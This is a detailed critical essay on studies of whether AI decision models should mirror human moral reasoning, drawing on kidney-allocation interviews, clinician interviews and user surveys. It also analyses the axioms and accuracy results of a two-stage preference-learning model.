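Ten of the 20 participants used an editing rule, meaning that they simplified or transformed a feature, for example by applying a threshold, before comparing the options. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations", whether one child or two might lose a parent. Another began to worry about waiting time once it reached five years. The interviewers had told everyone that people on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average, so that threshold probably came from the briefing,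 and a different briefing might have produced a different rule.

Seven participants pruned features, ignoring one they considered relevant because the two patients hardly differed on it. The participant who treated dependents as yes or no also ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and decided based on a five-year difference in life expectancy. A linear model can't represent this, because it gives each year of waiting the same weight whether the gap is small or large. Another participant compared life years first and considered dependents only if the life years were close, which resembles the priority heuristic.

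Four participants counted points when a choice was hard. In the second pair, one of them gave patient A three points, for dependents, life years and normal weight, and gave patient B two, for work hours and waiting time. This is nearly the equal-weights formula that Dawes defended. The participant then said that dependents and life years mattered more. Patient A was ahead on both, so counting them more heavily did not change the choice, and an engineer who saw only the choice could not have known that the participant did so.

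Some participants gave different reasons for counting the same feature. One wanted to know whether a patient had smoking, alcohol and drug use under control, as a sign of how the transplant would turn out. Another thought past behaviour should count against patients who had been warned that it could harm them. On a form that records only drinks per day, both might choose the patient who drinks less. As with Rules A and C, changing the form could reveal the difference. If it also recorded that the heavier drinker had completed treatment, the first participant might stop counting the drinking against that patient, while the second might continue to.

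*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* concludes from such accounts that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions. But after the three choices, the interviewers showed participants five descriptions of decision strategies and asked how well each fitted. Most participants said the best fit was weighting each feature by priority and then adding or comparing the weights. A chain of if-then rules came second, ahead of gut feeling, avoiding regret and seeking satisfaction. When the interviewers asked for the weights, participants could say which features mattered more but not by how much.

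The researchers trust the reasons participants gave during the choices more than their ratings of the strategies, because they found that many participants, when rating, confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. That is a fair reason, although the interviewers had invited the confusion by asking people to imagine writing hospital rules. But a model that first turned the number of dependents into "some" or "none" and then added up weights would fit much of both kinds of report. The interviews are therefore better evidence against linear models of the raw features than against adding up weights.

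They can't show how common any rule is. Even if the 20 participants were a random sample of Americans, a count of 10 would be compatible with a true share from about 30% to 70%. Someone may also use thresholds without mentioning one during three choices.

People who are still working out what they think don't yet have a settled process for a model to copy. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that work hours shouldn't matter but, when comparing the second pair of patients, began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six participants expressed uncertainty about their judgments. Another tried scoring the patients with points, found them equal and wanted more information.

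### What they said about AI

Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Most recommended leaving the final decision to a person.

One participant worried that AIs "don't think like a human" and "don't think like me", the closest any remark came to the claim about human-like reasoning. The researchers present this as a concern about mismatched decision processes. However, the participant explained that an AI might rank priorities differently, and an AI with different priorities would often choose different patients. The interviewers didn't ask how this participant would feel about an AI that made all the same choices through a different process.

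Other participants hoped an AI would not think like them. Three suspected they were biased, for example towards patients with dependents because they were parents themselves, and imagined an AI would be more objective. An AI that faithfully copied their reasoning would keep the bias they wanted to remove. Another participant wanted a computer to "do the cold math" so that the human following it would not have to feel guilty. Yet one thought an AI without empathy would be the most frightening outcome.

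### What clinicians ask for

The kidney participants were members of the public, and professionals may want different things. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, all familiar with machine-learning tools. Each interview included a scenario in which the AI contradicted the clinician. In the intensive care scenario, an alarm warned of an imminent cardiac arrest that the clinician hadn't suspected. In the emergency department scenario, the AI gave a high-risk score to a patient who looked well.

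The clinicians overwhelmingly said that a model's overall accuracy was not enough, and that their trust depended on its "clinical alignment". Tonekaboni and colleagues explain that when an alert sounds, clinicians expect a significant change in the patient, and they want the prediction to match it. They kept using a tool if it had repeatedly been right about their own patients. Although "clinical alignment" sounds like process alignment, the clinicians were asking for accuracy in the cases they see rather than on average.

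They also wanted to know which features led to a prediction, so they could compare the model's decision with their own judgment, especially when the two disagreed. A junior clinician said that a bare number would carry less weight than one whose meaning was clear. All ten wanted the features to agree with evidence-based practice. Agreement on features is a limited form of process alignment, because a model can use the same facts as a clinician and still combine them differently. For example, Rules A and C both use dependents and life years, but only Rule A adds up points.

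Explanations also helped clinicians justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Clinicians would even accept a less accurate model if they could see why it underperformed. When time was short, they had little use for explanations that showed similar past patients, although they thought these could help with a diagnosis. The usefulness of an explanation therefore depends partly on how long the clinician has to read it.

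Keswani and colleagues cite the Toronto interviews for a stronger claim, that some clinicians expect an AI with human-like strategies to be easier to interpret. They also cite *It Is a Moving Process* (Corti, Oltmans and colleagues, 2024), which studied how clinicians' need for explanations evolves in lung medicine. According to Keswani and colleagues, physicians in that study wanted to see the AI's critical steps in the language of their practice, with references to familiar evidence such as test results and medical literature. They particularly liked explanations that mirrored their own thinking. This supports the claim more directly than the Toronto findings do, but physicians can like an explanation that doesn't accurately describe how the AI reached its decision.

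Military medics seem to care about some differences in reasoning and not others. Keswani and colleagues cite 2025 work by Borders, Leung and Condon in which medics said they would delegate triage, the ranking of casualties for treatment, to colleagues who tolerated more or less personal risk than they did, within a professional range. Medics who ignored group membership in their own triage were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who put members of their own group first. If medics would judge machines as they judged these human colleagues, a decision model might need to match its user closely on a few moral points and only roughly elsewhere. However, the colleague who favored their own group would also have treated different patients first.

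### Asking people directly

Keswani and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had simply asked users whether they wanted AI to think like them, so they ran a pilot survey. They recruited 150 Americans through Prolific and excluded eight who had answered unusually fast or slowly. The survey described three types of AI:

- Process-Hidden AI cannot accurately say how it reached its output.
- Machine-Reasoning AI accurately explains its reasoning, but the reasoning can feel foreign and is very different from the user's own.
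- Human-Reasoning AI also explains itself accurately, and its designers meant it to mirror how "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem.

The survey then asked whether respondents could imagine any scenario in which they would prefer the human-reasoning type to either of the others if all three were equally accurate. Of the 142 remaining respondents, 123 (86.6%) said yes.

This is a very low bar, because respondents could say yes if they could imagine a single scenario, or if they only preferred this option to the AI that couldn't explain itself. Respondents weren't asked the same question about machine reasoning, which might also have received many yes answers. One respondent volunteered that machine reasoning would suit "finding new ways to solve problems".

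Respondents who said yes described their scenarios in their own words, and many asked for an explanation rather than similarity. They wanted to know how the AI reached its answer, to learn from its steps, or to catch its mistakes. A machine-reasoning AI would also have explained its answer. Others wanted help with relationships or emotions, and seem to have expected empathy from the human-reasoning type, although its description didn't mention any.

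A few answers concern similarity. One respondent found an AI more relatable when it decided the way they did. Another often presented results to corporate stakeholders and had learned that they "distrust unfamiliar reasoning". Someone in that position has a practical reason to want human-like reasoning, even if they would be content with the machine's. One respondent would choose human reasoning where "accuracy has to be 100%", which suggests that not everyone accepted the premise of equal accuracy.

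### Sixteen kinds of task

Respondents next chose one of the three types, or stated no preference, for each of 16 tasks. A statistically significant majority chose the human-reasoning type for five tasks, including advising on moral dilemmas, allocating scarce medical resources, deciding bail eligibility, and military targeting.

In the other 11 tasks, it did not win a significant majority. Respondents tended to prefer machine reasoning for troubleshooting software, analysing investment risk and flagging fraudulent card payments. For scheduling meetings and predicting the weather, those with a preference leaned towards the AI that couldn't explain itself, which would be surprising if people valued explanations for their own sake. Perhaps they didn't mind a hidden process because they thought they would never need to inspect it.

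The count of five is cautious because Keswani and colleagues widened their margins of error to allow for the number of tasks. With 142 respondents and 16 tasks, a type would need roughly 62% of the vote to count as having a clear majority. Human reasoning could have led in some of the other 11 tasks, or even won narrow majorities, without reaching that threshold.

Respondents' preferences fit the argument that process matters most where nobody can check the results. Investment risk and card fraud leave records that people can check a system against, whereas moral dilemmas and kidney allocation have no ground truth. Bail is a partial exception, because courts can observe whether a released defendant reoffends, but not whether releasing that defendant was fair. High stakes alone don't explain the pattern, because respondents leaned towards machine reasoning for investment risk even though a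 bad investment can ruin someone.

The bail question also reversed the respondent's role. It asked about an AI "determining your eligibility for parole or bail", so the AI would be deciding the respondent's own case. Someone who prefers human reasoning there wants to be judged in a recognisably human way, which is reasonable but differs from the physician's wish for a system that decides as she would.

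### How much of the vote did the wording attract?

The human-reasoning AI also had the most attractive description. The survey described only this system as thoughtful and informed, qualities most people would like in an adviser, and it described the machine's reasoning as foreign. A respondent who cared only about good judgment might have chosen the human-reasoning type because it sounded wiser. A fairer test would describe two thoughtful, well-informed systems, only one of which reasons as the respondent does.

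The description didn't specify the respondent's own reasoning either. A thoughtful, informed person might ignore a patient's drinking while the respondent would count it. The 16-task results are about human reasoning in general, so justifying a separate model for each person requires more specific evidence.

Keswani and colleagues asked respondents to imagine an autonomous vehicle facing an unavoidable accident, and then a hospital AI allocating kidneys. For each, respondents rated how desirable it was for the AI to decide "in a similar way" to how they would themselves, given enough time and information. More than 25% called this essential, and another 25% called it very desirable. Most respondents considered accuracy essential. More than half gave one of the top two ratings to truthful explanations, to understandable ones, to the ability to adjust the AI's reasoning, and to the correction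 of systematic errors and biases.

The phrase "in a similar way" can mean by similar steps or with similar results. No other quality on the list covered an AI that simply made the same choices as the respondent. The accuracy item was about whether the AI reliably carried out its programmed strategy, which even an AI with a repugnant strategy could do. Respondents who only wanted the AI to match their choices would therefore have had to vote for similarity.

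Respondents also rated how much five qualities would affect their trust, on a scale from 0 to 5, once for low-stakes uses and once for high-stakes ones. They supplied their own examples, most often films and restaurants for low stakes and medicine for high stakes. Every quality mattered more when the stakes were high:

| Quality of the AI | Average rise from low to high stakes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
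| Explains itself clearly | 0.80 | 0.57 to 1.05 |
| Corrects errors and biases the user is prone to | 0.76 | 0.51 to 0.99 |
| Carries out its strategy accurately | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.85 |
| Lets the user adjust its strategy | 0.55 | 0.33 to 0.79 |
| Decides in a similar way to the user | 0.37 | 0.11 to 0.62 |

Of the five qualities, similarity rose least in rated importance. The main text of the paper reports p < 0.001 for all five, but the appendix gives p = 0.002 for similarity, which is still strong evidence of a rise. The small size of the rise matters more than this discrepancy, because the claim is specifically about high stakes. One possible explanation is that similarity already counts for a lot in low-stakes choices, since an AI that picks a film should share its user's taste. The ratings may then measure the importance of shared taste in low-stakes choices and of shared reasoning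 in high-stakes ones.

The second-largest rise was for correcting the user's own errors. Combined with the wish for similarity, this result suggests that many respondents want an improved version of their own reasoning rather than a copy. The qualification about sufficient time and information also suggests this, because it excludes decisions people make when they are rushed or badly informed.

### The best comparison in the survey

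In the most informative question, respondents were asked to rank six AI systems for the vehicle and kidney cases, assuming that all six matched their own considered decisions equally well overall. The systems differed in whether respondents could understand them, whether respondents could modify them, and whether their reasoning mirrored how respondents would want to decide. This is close to the physician's dilemma because it holds accuracy fixed and includes machine reasoning that is easy to understand.

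In both cases the most popular system was a human-reasoning AI that was understandable and modifiable. An understandable human-reasoning AI that users could not modify came second, and an understandable machine-reasoning AI that they could modify came third. Respondents as a group therefore ranked familiar reasoning above being able to modify unfamiliar reasoning, even though control is what Terry and colleagues mean by process alignment. Dislike of opacity can't explain this result, since the explanations of all three systems were easy to understand.

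The ranking is the survey's best evidence for the claim, but the question's wording made it easy to favor human reasoning. Respondents read that the machine's process was very different from the one they "would want to use", and few people will rank a process they wouldn't want above one they would. Because a ranking also forces people to put one system above another, someone who barely cared about the difference would give the same order as someone who would refuse to use the machine at all. The survey could have measured the strength of the preference by asking how much accuracy respondents would give up for familiar reasoning. If most would give up none, similarity would matter only when choosing between equally accurate systems.

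The respondents didn't have to use any of these systems and lost nothing by choosing one over another. People who say they want familiar reasoning might accept a system that reasons differently after watching it succeed for a month, as the Toronto clinicians' comments about repeated success suggest. Experiments in which people decide whether to trust an AI or delegate to it are better evidence on that point. Keswani and colleagues call their survey a proof of concept and ask for wider samples, including people outside the United States and people with different kinds of expertise.

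### Bail and the duty to justify

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, the study of bail decisions that Cousins and colleagues cite, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked people about duties rather than preferences. They ran two experiments with 200 participants each, using 100 real cases from Broward County, Florida, in which a commercial tool called COMPAS had scored defendants' risk from 1 to 10. They turned scores of 1 to 5 into a recommendation to grant bail and higher scores into a recommendation to deny it. An AI or a human gave advice about bail in the first experiment and made the decision in the second.

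Participants judged these agents on eight kinds of responsibility, including blame, liability and authority. One statement was that the agent "should justify their advice". Participants expected justification from both AI and human agents, whether the agent was an advisor or a decision-maker. They blamed the two about equally but assigned humans more responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task.

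*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* presents this as evidence that people expect AI to justify its judgments and decision processes "to the same extent as humans". But people can expect as much justification from an AI as from a judge without expecting the same kind. The statement wasn't about whether the AI's reasons should resemble a judge's, so a system that truthfully reported a calculation no judge would make could satisfy it. The result from Lima and colleagues suggests that people want explanations, which the survey's machine-reasoning AI would also provide.

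### Can people report how they decide?

The interviews in particular depend on people knowing how they decide, and psychologists have doubted this for decades. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe how they reach a judgment, and that they explain the judgment with a plausible theory of what would cause it.

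The kidney participants may have done the same. "The suffering is enormous in both situations" is a good reason to treat one dependent and two alike, but someone could sincerely give that reason after choosing on other grounds. Researchers could test this by showing new people the same pairs and choices and asking them to guess the reasons. If their guesses resembled the participants' explanations, those explanations might come from common sense about kidney allocation rather than from insight into the participants' own thinking.

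Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to such doubts in 1980, arguing that reports are more reliable when people voice their thoughts during a task than when they explain themselves afterwards. The kidney interviewers asked people to think aloud, which helps, but they also asked for justifications, which may have encouraged people to look for respectable reasons.

Keswani and colleagues accept that people can't always explain their reasoning accurately and may misrepresent it. They maintain that self-reports are still more accurate than many other kinds of evidence, citing Corneille and Gawronski's *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* (2024). Implicit measures infer thoughts and feelings from performance, such as response times and error rates, under conditions that favour automatic responses. Corneille and Gawronski argue that researchers often choose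 these measures because they are mistaken about the weaknesses of self-reports, and that asking people directly is usually better.

Keswani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from that comparison than it supports. Implicit measures and self-reports are both meant to capture what a person thinks or feels. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know a good deal about this, but doubted that they could observe the steps leading to a judgment. A participant may know that she cares about children losing a parent and still be wrong about how this affected her choice. Corneille and Gawronski later clarified in a published reply that their conclusion applies specifically to the implicit measures they reviewed and the research questions they discussed. Their conclusion doesn't establish that a stated decision rule is more trustworthy than evidence from choices or an information board.

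Self-reports are stronger evidence of what people value or would approve of. An engineer can also treat a stated rule as a hypothesis and test it against further choices. For example, the participant who treats having dependents as a yes-or-no question could answer more questions like the one that separates Rule A from Rule B. The interviews included only three pairs per person, too few for such a test.

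## A model built to follow the decision steps people report

To test whether people use the rules they state, an engineer needs a model class that can express those rules. Linear models can't express thresholds, and neural networks can but may make them hard to see. Cousins and colleagues therefore based their model class on what people had said in the kidney interviews. Participants described simplifying the facts about each patient and then combining what was left, so the model has the same two stages. Cousins and colleagues derive its formula from five axioms, then test it on the choices of real people and of simulated decision-makers whose rules they wrote themselves.

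### Edit each feature, then combine

The first stage applies an editing rule to each feature. For each feature i, the learning method finds a function h_i that turns every possible value into a number of points, without the modeller specifying the rule in advance. The shape of the function shows what kind of rule the method has learned. A physician who cares only whether a patient has dependents might give 0 points for none and 0.5 points for one or more. If she ignores a feature, every value gets the same number of points. If each extra year of life matters less to her than the one before, the function flattens as the years increase. If she takes a feature at face value, the function is a straight line.

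Psychologists have described such editing for decades. Cousins and colleagues cite Henry Montgomery, who in 1983 described a phase in which people separate relevant information from what they can discard. They also cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory of risky choice includes editing.

In the second stage, which Cousins and colleagues call dominance testing, the decision-maker compares the edited patients. She could count how many features favour each patient, or go by the most prominent feature on which they still differ. Or she could add up each patient's points and usually choose the patient with the higher total, with more randomness when the totals are close. The general framework allows all three methods, but the models Cousins and colleagues fit use only the adding of points.

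### The five axioms

Each axiom restricts what a person chooses but not how she decides. Let H(x1, x2) be the probability that she chooses patient 1 over patient 2.

1. Complementarity: the order in which she sees the patients makes no difference, so H(x1, x2) = 1 − H(x2, x1).
2. Weak transitivity: how she chooses between patients 1 and 2, and between patients 2 and 3, determines how she chooses between patients 1 and 3. In symbols, H(x1, x3) = f(H(x1, x2), H(x2, x3)) for some continuous function f.
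3. Codomain span: for every patient x1 and every probability p between 0 and 1, there is a possible patient x2 for whom H(x1, x2) = p.
4. Noninteractive compositionality: take patient x1 and change one feature to get x2′, a different feature to get x2″, or both to get x2‴. Then H(x1, x2′) and H(x1, x2″) together determine H(x1, x2‴).
5. Conditionally interactive compositionality: the fourth axiom holds whenever neither change affects a feature in a chosen set ω, which Cousins and colleagues call the context.

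Someone who tends to pick whichever patient appears on the left violates complementarity. Codomain span is a technical condition that can't literally hold in the kidney data. One of the studies described patients by four features with three values each, so only 81 patients are possible, and they can't produce every probability between 0 and 1.

Cousins and colleagues think many people would want their decisions to satisfy the first three axioms. They expect the last two to hold only for some people and some decisions.

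### From the axioms to a formula

Complementarity alone lets a modeller give each patient a score and make the choice depend on the gap between two scores, but we learn almost nothing about the person choosing from this. Suppose three patients have scores of 1, 2 and 4. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, all different, so a lookup table from gaps to probabilities can store any set of answers, even one in which the person prefers the second patient to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

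Scores become meaningful once weak transitivity and codomain span hold too. Cousins and colleagues prove that there is then an S-shaped function σ that converts gaps into probabilities, and that gaps add up along a chain of patients:

H(x1, x3) = σ(σ⁻¹(H(x1, x2)) + σ⁻¹(H(x2, x3)))

Here σ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a gap. Suppose σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, and the physician chooses patient 1 over patient 2, and patient 2 over patient 3, each with probability 0.73. Each probability corresponds to a gap of 1, so the gap between patients 1 and 3 is 2, and she chooses patient 1 over patient 3 with probability 0.88. Since gaps add, a modeller can set any one patient's score to zero and measure the others from there. This gives each patient a score h(x), with H(x1, x2) = σ(h(x1) − h(x2)).

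This result is stronger than the name "weak transitivity" suggests. Cousins and colleagues stress that the axiom alone does not assume that preferences are transitive or come from a single underlying utility. But the first three axioms together imply such a utility, and someone who ranks patients by one score cannot prefer patient 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Tversky's 1969 paper on intransitive preferences, which Cousins and colleagues cite as evidence against the classical axioms of choice, is therefore also evidence against their own first three axioms taken together.

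The fourth axiom is meant to split the score into separate points for each feature, which gives the two-stage formula:

H(x1, x2) = σ(Σ [h_i(x1) − h_i(x2)])

The sum runs over all the features, and h_i(x1) is the number of points patient 1 gets for feature i.

However, the fourth axiom as worded is slightly too weak to guarantee this. Suppose features can take any positive value, each patient's strength is the number of dependents plus the decades of life gained, and the physician chooses each patient with probability proportional to strength. A patient with one dependent and a gain of one decade has a strength of 2. Raising either feature to 3 gives a strength of 4, so she chooses that patient over the original with odds of 2 to 1. Raising both gives a strength of 6 and odds of 3 to 1.

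Under this rule, the odds for both changes equal the odds for one change plus the odds for the other, minus one. So the odds for the single changes determine the odds for both, as the fourth axiom requires. The rule also satisfies the first three axioms, but it doesn't fit the formula, in which a feature cancels out when two patients are equal on it. Under the rule, a patient with three dependents beats a patient with one 67% of the time if both would gain one decade, but only 60% of the time if both would gain three.

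The published proof relies on symmetry at this step, but symmetry doesn't rule out the example. A stricter axiom, requiring that features on which the patients are equal never affect the choice, would close this gap in the proof. The fitted models are unaffected, because Cousins and colleagues can use the formula whether or not the axioms imply it. But the axioms give the formula less independent support than the theorem suggests.

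The formula becomes logistic regression, the linear model that gave each dependent 0.5 points, if every editing function is a straight line (h_i(x) is a weight times the feature's value) and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. Replacing the Bradley-Terry curve with the normal curve gives probit regression, another standard method. Cousins and colleagues mainly use a broader class, in which each editing function can be any curve that only rises or only falls. This class includes the physician's threshold, which logistic regression cannot represent.

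Cousins and colleagues also show when the Bradley-Terry curve is the right σ. Suppose a person is choosing among three or more patients, and adding another patient never changes the ratio between her probabilities of choosing any two of the others. Under this condition, which Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, σ must be the Bradley-Terry curve. In practice the choice of curve makes little difference. If she favours patient 1 over 2 and patient 2 over 3 with probability 0.84 each, she favours patient 1 over 3 with probability 0.97 under the Bradley-Terry curve and 0.98 under the normal curve.

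### Letting one feature change how another counts

In the basic formula, a year of life is worth the same whatever else is true of the patient. The fifth axiom relaxes this by letting the features in the context change how the other features count, so the model has a different set of editing functions for each value of the context.

Suppose the context is the number of dependents. A patient with no dependents might get 1 point for a gain of two or more decades, while a patient with dependents gets 2 points for having them and nothing for any gain. If the first patient has a gain that large, the model gives the patient with dependents a 73% chance of getting the kidney. Two patients with dependents always tie at 2 points, even if one of them would live decades longer.

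This flexibility requires more parameters. With four features that take three values each, logistic regression needs four weights. A separate curve for each feature needs eight numbers, because only differences in points matter and one value of each feature can be set at zero. One context feature raises the total to 20. Cousins and colleagues therefore allow only one context feature per person and add a small penalty that discourages large differences between the curves for different contexts.

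### A simulated decision-maker

Researchers can't directly observe the true rule behind a real person's choices, so Cousins and colleagues also wrote five programs that make kidney decisions by known rules, using elements from the interviews. The first, DM1 ("decision-maker 1"), gives a patient one point each for having the higher gain in life years, having any dependents, and having waited more than six years. It then subtracts patient B's score from patient A's, adds a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and chooses patient A if the result is positive.

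Suppose patient A would gain 15 years, has one dependent and has waited two years, while patient B would gain 10 years, has three dependents and has waited three years. Both get the point for dependents and neither gets the point for waiting. A leads by one point because of the higher gain. DM1 chooses A unless the random number is below −1, so it chooses A with probability 0.84. That probability would be 0.98 with a two-point lead and 0.50 with equal scores. Even a perfect copy of DM1 would make many wrong predictions, because the random number is unpredictable.

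The fitted two-stage model recovered two of DM1's three rules well. Its curve for dependents jumps between none and one, and its curve for waiting time rises after six years. The model's predictive accuracy was 0.76, against 0.74 for logistic regression and 0.68 for a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. DM1's thresholds were not easy to see in either of the other models.

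But the formula can't represent DM1's rule about life years. That rule gives the point to whichever patient has the higher gain, by any margin, while the formula has to give each gain a fixed number of points. If three patients differ only in their gains of 10, 20 and 30 years, DM1 gives the 20-year patient a one-point lead over the 10-year patient, and the 30-year patient a one-point lead over each of the others. In the formula, the 30-year patient's lead over the 10-year patient has to be the sum of the other two leads, which is two points instead of one.

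DM1 also violates weak transitivity. For these three patients, probabilities of 0.84 and 0.84 along the chain lead to 0.84 overall. If the patients had equal gains and differed only in the points for dependents and waiting, the same two probabilities could lead to 0.98 overall, and no single function f can return both results from the same inputs.

The model can therefore only approximate DM1's gaps on life years. The evenly spaced points that come closest are 0, 0.67 and 1.33. They put neighbouring gains 0.67 apart, which is too small a gap, and the lowest and highest gains 1.33 apart, which is too large. On the normal curve, these gaps give probabilities of 0.75 and 0.91, whereas DM1's probability is always 0.84.

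Predictive accuracy can't detect this error. If a modeller combined the compromise with DM1's other two rules, the model would favour the same patient as DM1 in every pair where DM1 favours one. When the patients tie, DM1 chooses at random, so any prediction is right half the time on average. The model would therefore score as well, on average, as a perfect copy of DM1, even though it misdescribes the rule about life years.

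### Comparisons the formula leaves out

The formula assigns points to each patient separately, so it can't represent rules that depend on how the two patients compare on a feature. The problem with life years is one example of this limit.

The fifth program, DM5, uses only such a rule. It counts how many features favour each patient and chooses the patient with more, a rule that psychologists call tallying. Suppose three patients have the same criminal record and differ as follows:

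| Patient | Dependents | Life years gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

DM5 chooses patient 1 over patient 2 because patient 1 has more dependents and has waited longer. It chooses patient 2 over patient 3 because of dependents and life years, and patient 3 over patient 1 because of life years and waiting time. The formula would need to give patient 1 more points than patient 2, patient 2 more than patient 3, and patient 3 more than patient 1, which is impossible. This is probably part of why DM5 was the only simulated decision-maker for which the two-stage model didn't beat both logistic regression and a neural network.

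Cousins and colleagues describe the second stage of their software as tallying, but the software averages the edited points. Averaging keeps information about the size of each advantage, but DM5 discards that information.

Real people may use these rules. In the interviews, some participants counted points for whichever patient was ahead on each feature, and some ignored a feature when the patients hardly differed on it. The formula can't reproduce the second habit either. If a two-year difference in waiting time never counts, patients who have waited zero, two and four years must all get the same number of points, so a four-year difference can't count. Conditional editing doesn't help, because the context includes only the patient's own features, not the other patient's.

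The two-stage model follows some of the steps people reported, such as applying thresholds and diminishing returns. But where people described comparing the patients directly, the model uses a sum instead.

### What the data and the scores were

The human choices came from a dataset that Kyle Boerstler and others published in 2024 to study whether people's moral judgments stay stable. Participants answered 60 questions a day for ten days. Study One, described earlier, had 15 participants and four features. Study Two had 40 participants and five features: elderly dependents, life years gained, years waiting, weekly work hours after the transplant, and obesity.

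Cousins and colleagues removed sessions in which a participant had failed an attention check, and the questions that Boerstler and others had repeated to test for stability, so that the remaining pairs would be a random sample. This left about 383 answers per person in Study One and 330 in Study Two. Each simulated decision-maker answered 1,000 questions. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person or simulated decision-maker and averaged its accuracy over 20 random 70-30 splits.

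They trained two versions of their model. One minimises cross-entropy loss, the logarithmic penalty described earlier for logistic regression. The other minimises hinge loss, which penalises the model when the chosen patient isn't ahead by a large enough margin. The hinge version doesn't produce probabilities, but it better suits a test that only counts correct choices.

The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets:

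| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, cross-entropy | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.90 (0.05) | 0.89 (0.10) |
| Two-stage, hinge | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.08) |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.07) |
| Generalised additive model | 0.87 (0.09) | 0.84 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.08) |
| Drift diffusion | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.88 (0.05) | not run |
| Bradley-Terry with a neural network | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.78 (0.06) | 0.77 (0.06) |
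| Neural network | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.86 (0.06) | 0.87 (0.08) |
| Decision tree | 0.83 (0.06) | 0.79 (0.06) | 0.82 (0.11) |

According to the abstract, the proposed models "match or surpass the accuracy of prior models", and the averages support that. For real people, though, the two-stage model only matched logistic regression. The two tied in Study One, and the two-stage model led by 0.01 in Study Two, or about one answer in a test of 99. The standard deviation there was 0.05, so accuracy varied much more between participants than between the two models.

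Cousins and colleagues report results for each participant and describe their model's accuracy as comparable to that of logistic regression for all of them. A large spread alone wouldn't rule out a real advantage, because both models predict the same people and one could be slightly better for nearly everyone.

Two models can easily be this close even if people use thresholds. Suppose someone gives 0 points for no dependents and 1 point for one or two. A linear model can give 0 points for none, 0.5 for one and 1 for two. It gets the comparison between none and two right, understates the gap between none and one, and adds a false gap between one and two. Each error is half a point and changes the predicted choice only when the other features are nearly balanced. With dependents limited to 0, 1 and 2, such cases may be rare.

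The test questions came from the same random mix as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show which model would do better on a patient with eight dependents. It also doesn't show how much better a model could have done. If a participant gives her usual answer to a repeated question only 90% of the time, no model can be expected to score much above 0.90 for her. The researchers could have used the repeated questions to estimate that limit for each participant.

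### What the other models add to the comparison

On the simulated data, the two-stage model's lead over logistic regression is larger, at 0.04. But Cousins and colleagues based both the simulated rules and the model's design on the same interviews, so this test mainly shows that the method can learn the kind of rules it was designed to learn. The test is still useful, because a method that failed it would not work for real people either.

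The generalised additive model is a more informative comparison. This standard statistical tool fits a curve to each feature and adds the results, and it makes no claim about psychology. Cousins and colleagues note that their fourth axiom essentially describes a model of this type. They used no context feature on the simulated data, so their model differed there mostly in treating the two patients symmetrically and in requiring each curve to only rise or only fall. Their model scored 0.89 and the additive model 0.88. Most of the gain over logistic regression therefore seems to come from allowing curves, which a statistician might have done without interviewing people about how they decide.

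The additive model did worse on the real participants, at 0.87 and 0.84, possibly because it used splines. These are smooth curves suited to features with many values, and most features in these studies had only three values.

Drift diffusion also models the decision process. It treats a decision as evidence building up to a threshold, so it uses response times as well as choices. It scored 0.89 and 0.88 on the real participants, close to the two-stage model, although it describes a very different process, so choices alone give little reason to prefer either description.

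The version of Bradley-Terry in the table uses a neural network to score each patient. The network can approximate almost any scoring rule, including the two-stage ones, but it reached only 0.78 in Study Two. A network that can express someone's rule may still not learn it from a few hundred answers. Cousins and colleagues also trained their models on smaller sets of 10 to 100 answers, and the two-stage model reached high accuracy with fewer answers than the other models, most clearly for the simulated decision-makers. This is useful in practice because few physicians would answer 600 questions over ten days.

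### Participant 4

Cousins and colleagues illustrate what their model can reveal with a participant from Study One, whom they call P4. From the hinge version of the model, they read off five features of P4's decisions:

- Dependents and drinking matter most.
- Past crimes hardly matter.
- Life decades gained matter only if the patient has no dependents.
- The step from no dependents to one matters much more than the step from one to two.
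- For some numbers of dependents, P4 also applies thresholds to life decades and drinking.

The two-stage model predicted P4's choices with an accuracy of 0.78. Logistic regression scored 0.76 and revealed only the first two features. A decision tree scored 0.70 and revealed the first, third and fourth.

The lead over logistic regression is small. If P4 answered about as many questions as the average participant, each test contained about 115 answers, so a lead of 0.02 amounts to two or three answers. The decision tree is better evidence for the fitted rules. It is built quite differently but also contains both the threshold on dependents and the way dependents change the role of life years, so these patterns are less likely to be a by-product of one model class.

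If the five rules are correct, the tree captured more of P4's decision process than logistic regression did, even though it predicted P4's choices less accurately. In that case, someone choosing between the two models by accuracy alone would have picked logistic regression and learned less about how P4 decides.

P4 may not be typical. The average accuracy in Study One was 0.90, and the accuracy for P4 was about two standard deviations lower. P4 may have answered inconsistently, or may have used a rule that none of these models can express.

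Nobody asked P4 whether the rules were right. The interview participants answered for themselves, so their accounts can't confirm a rule that the software attributed to someone else.

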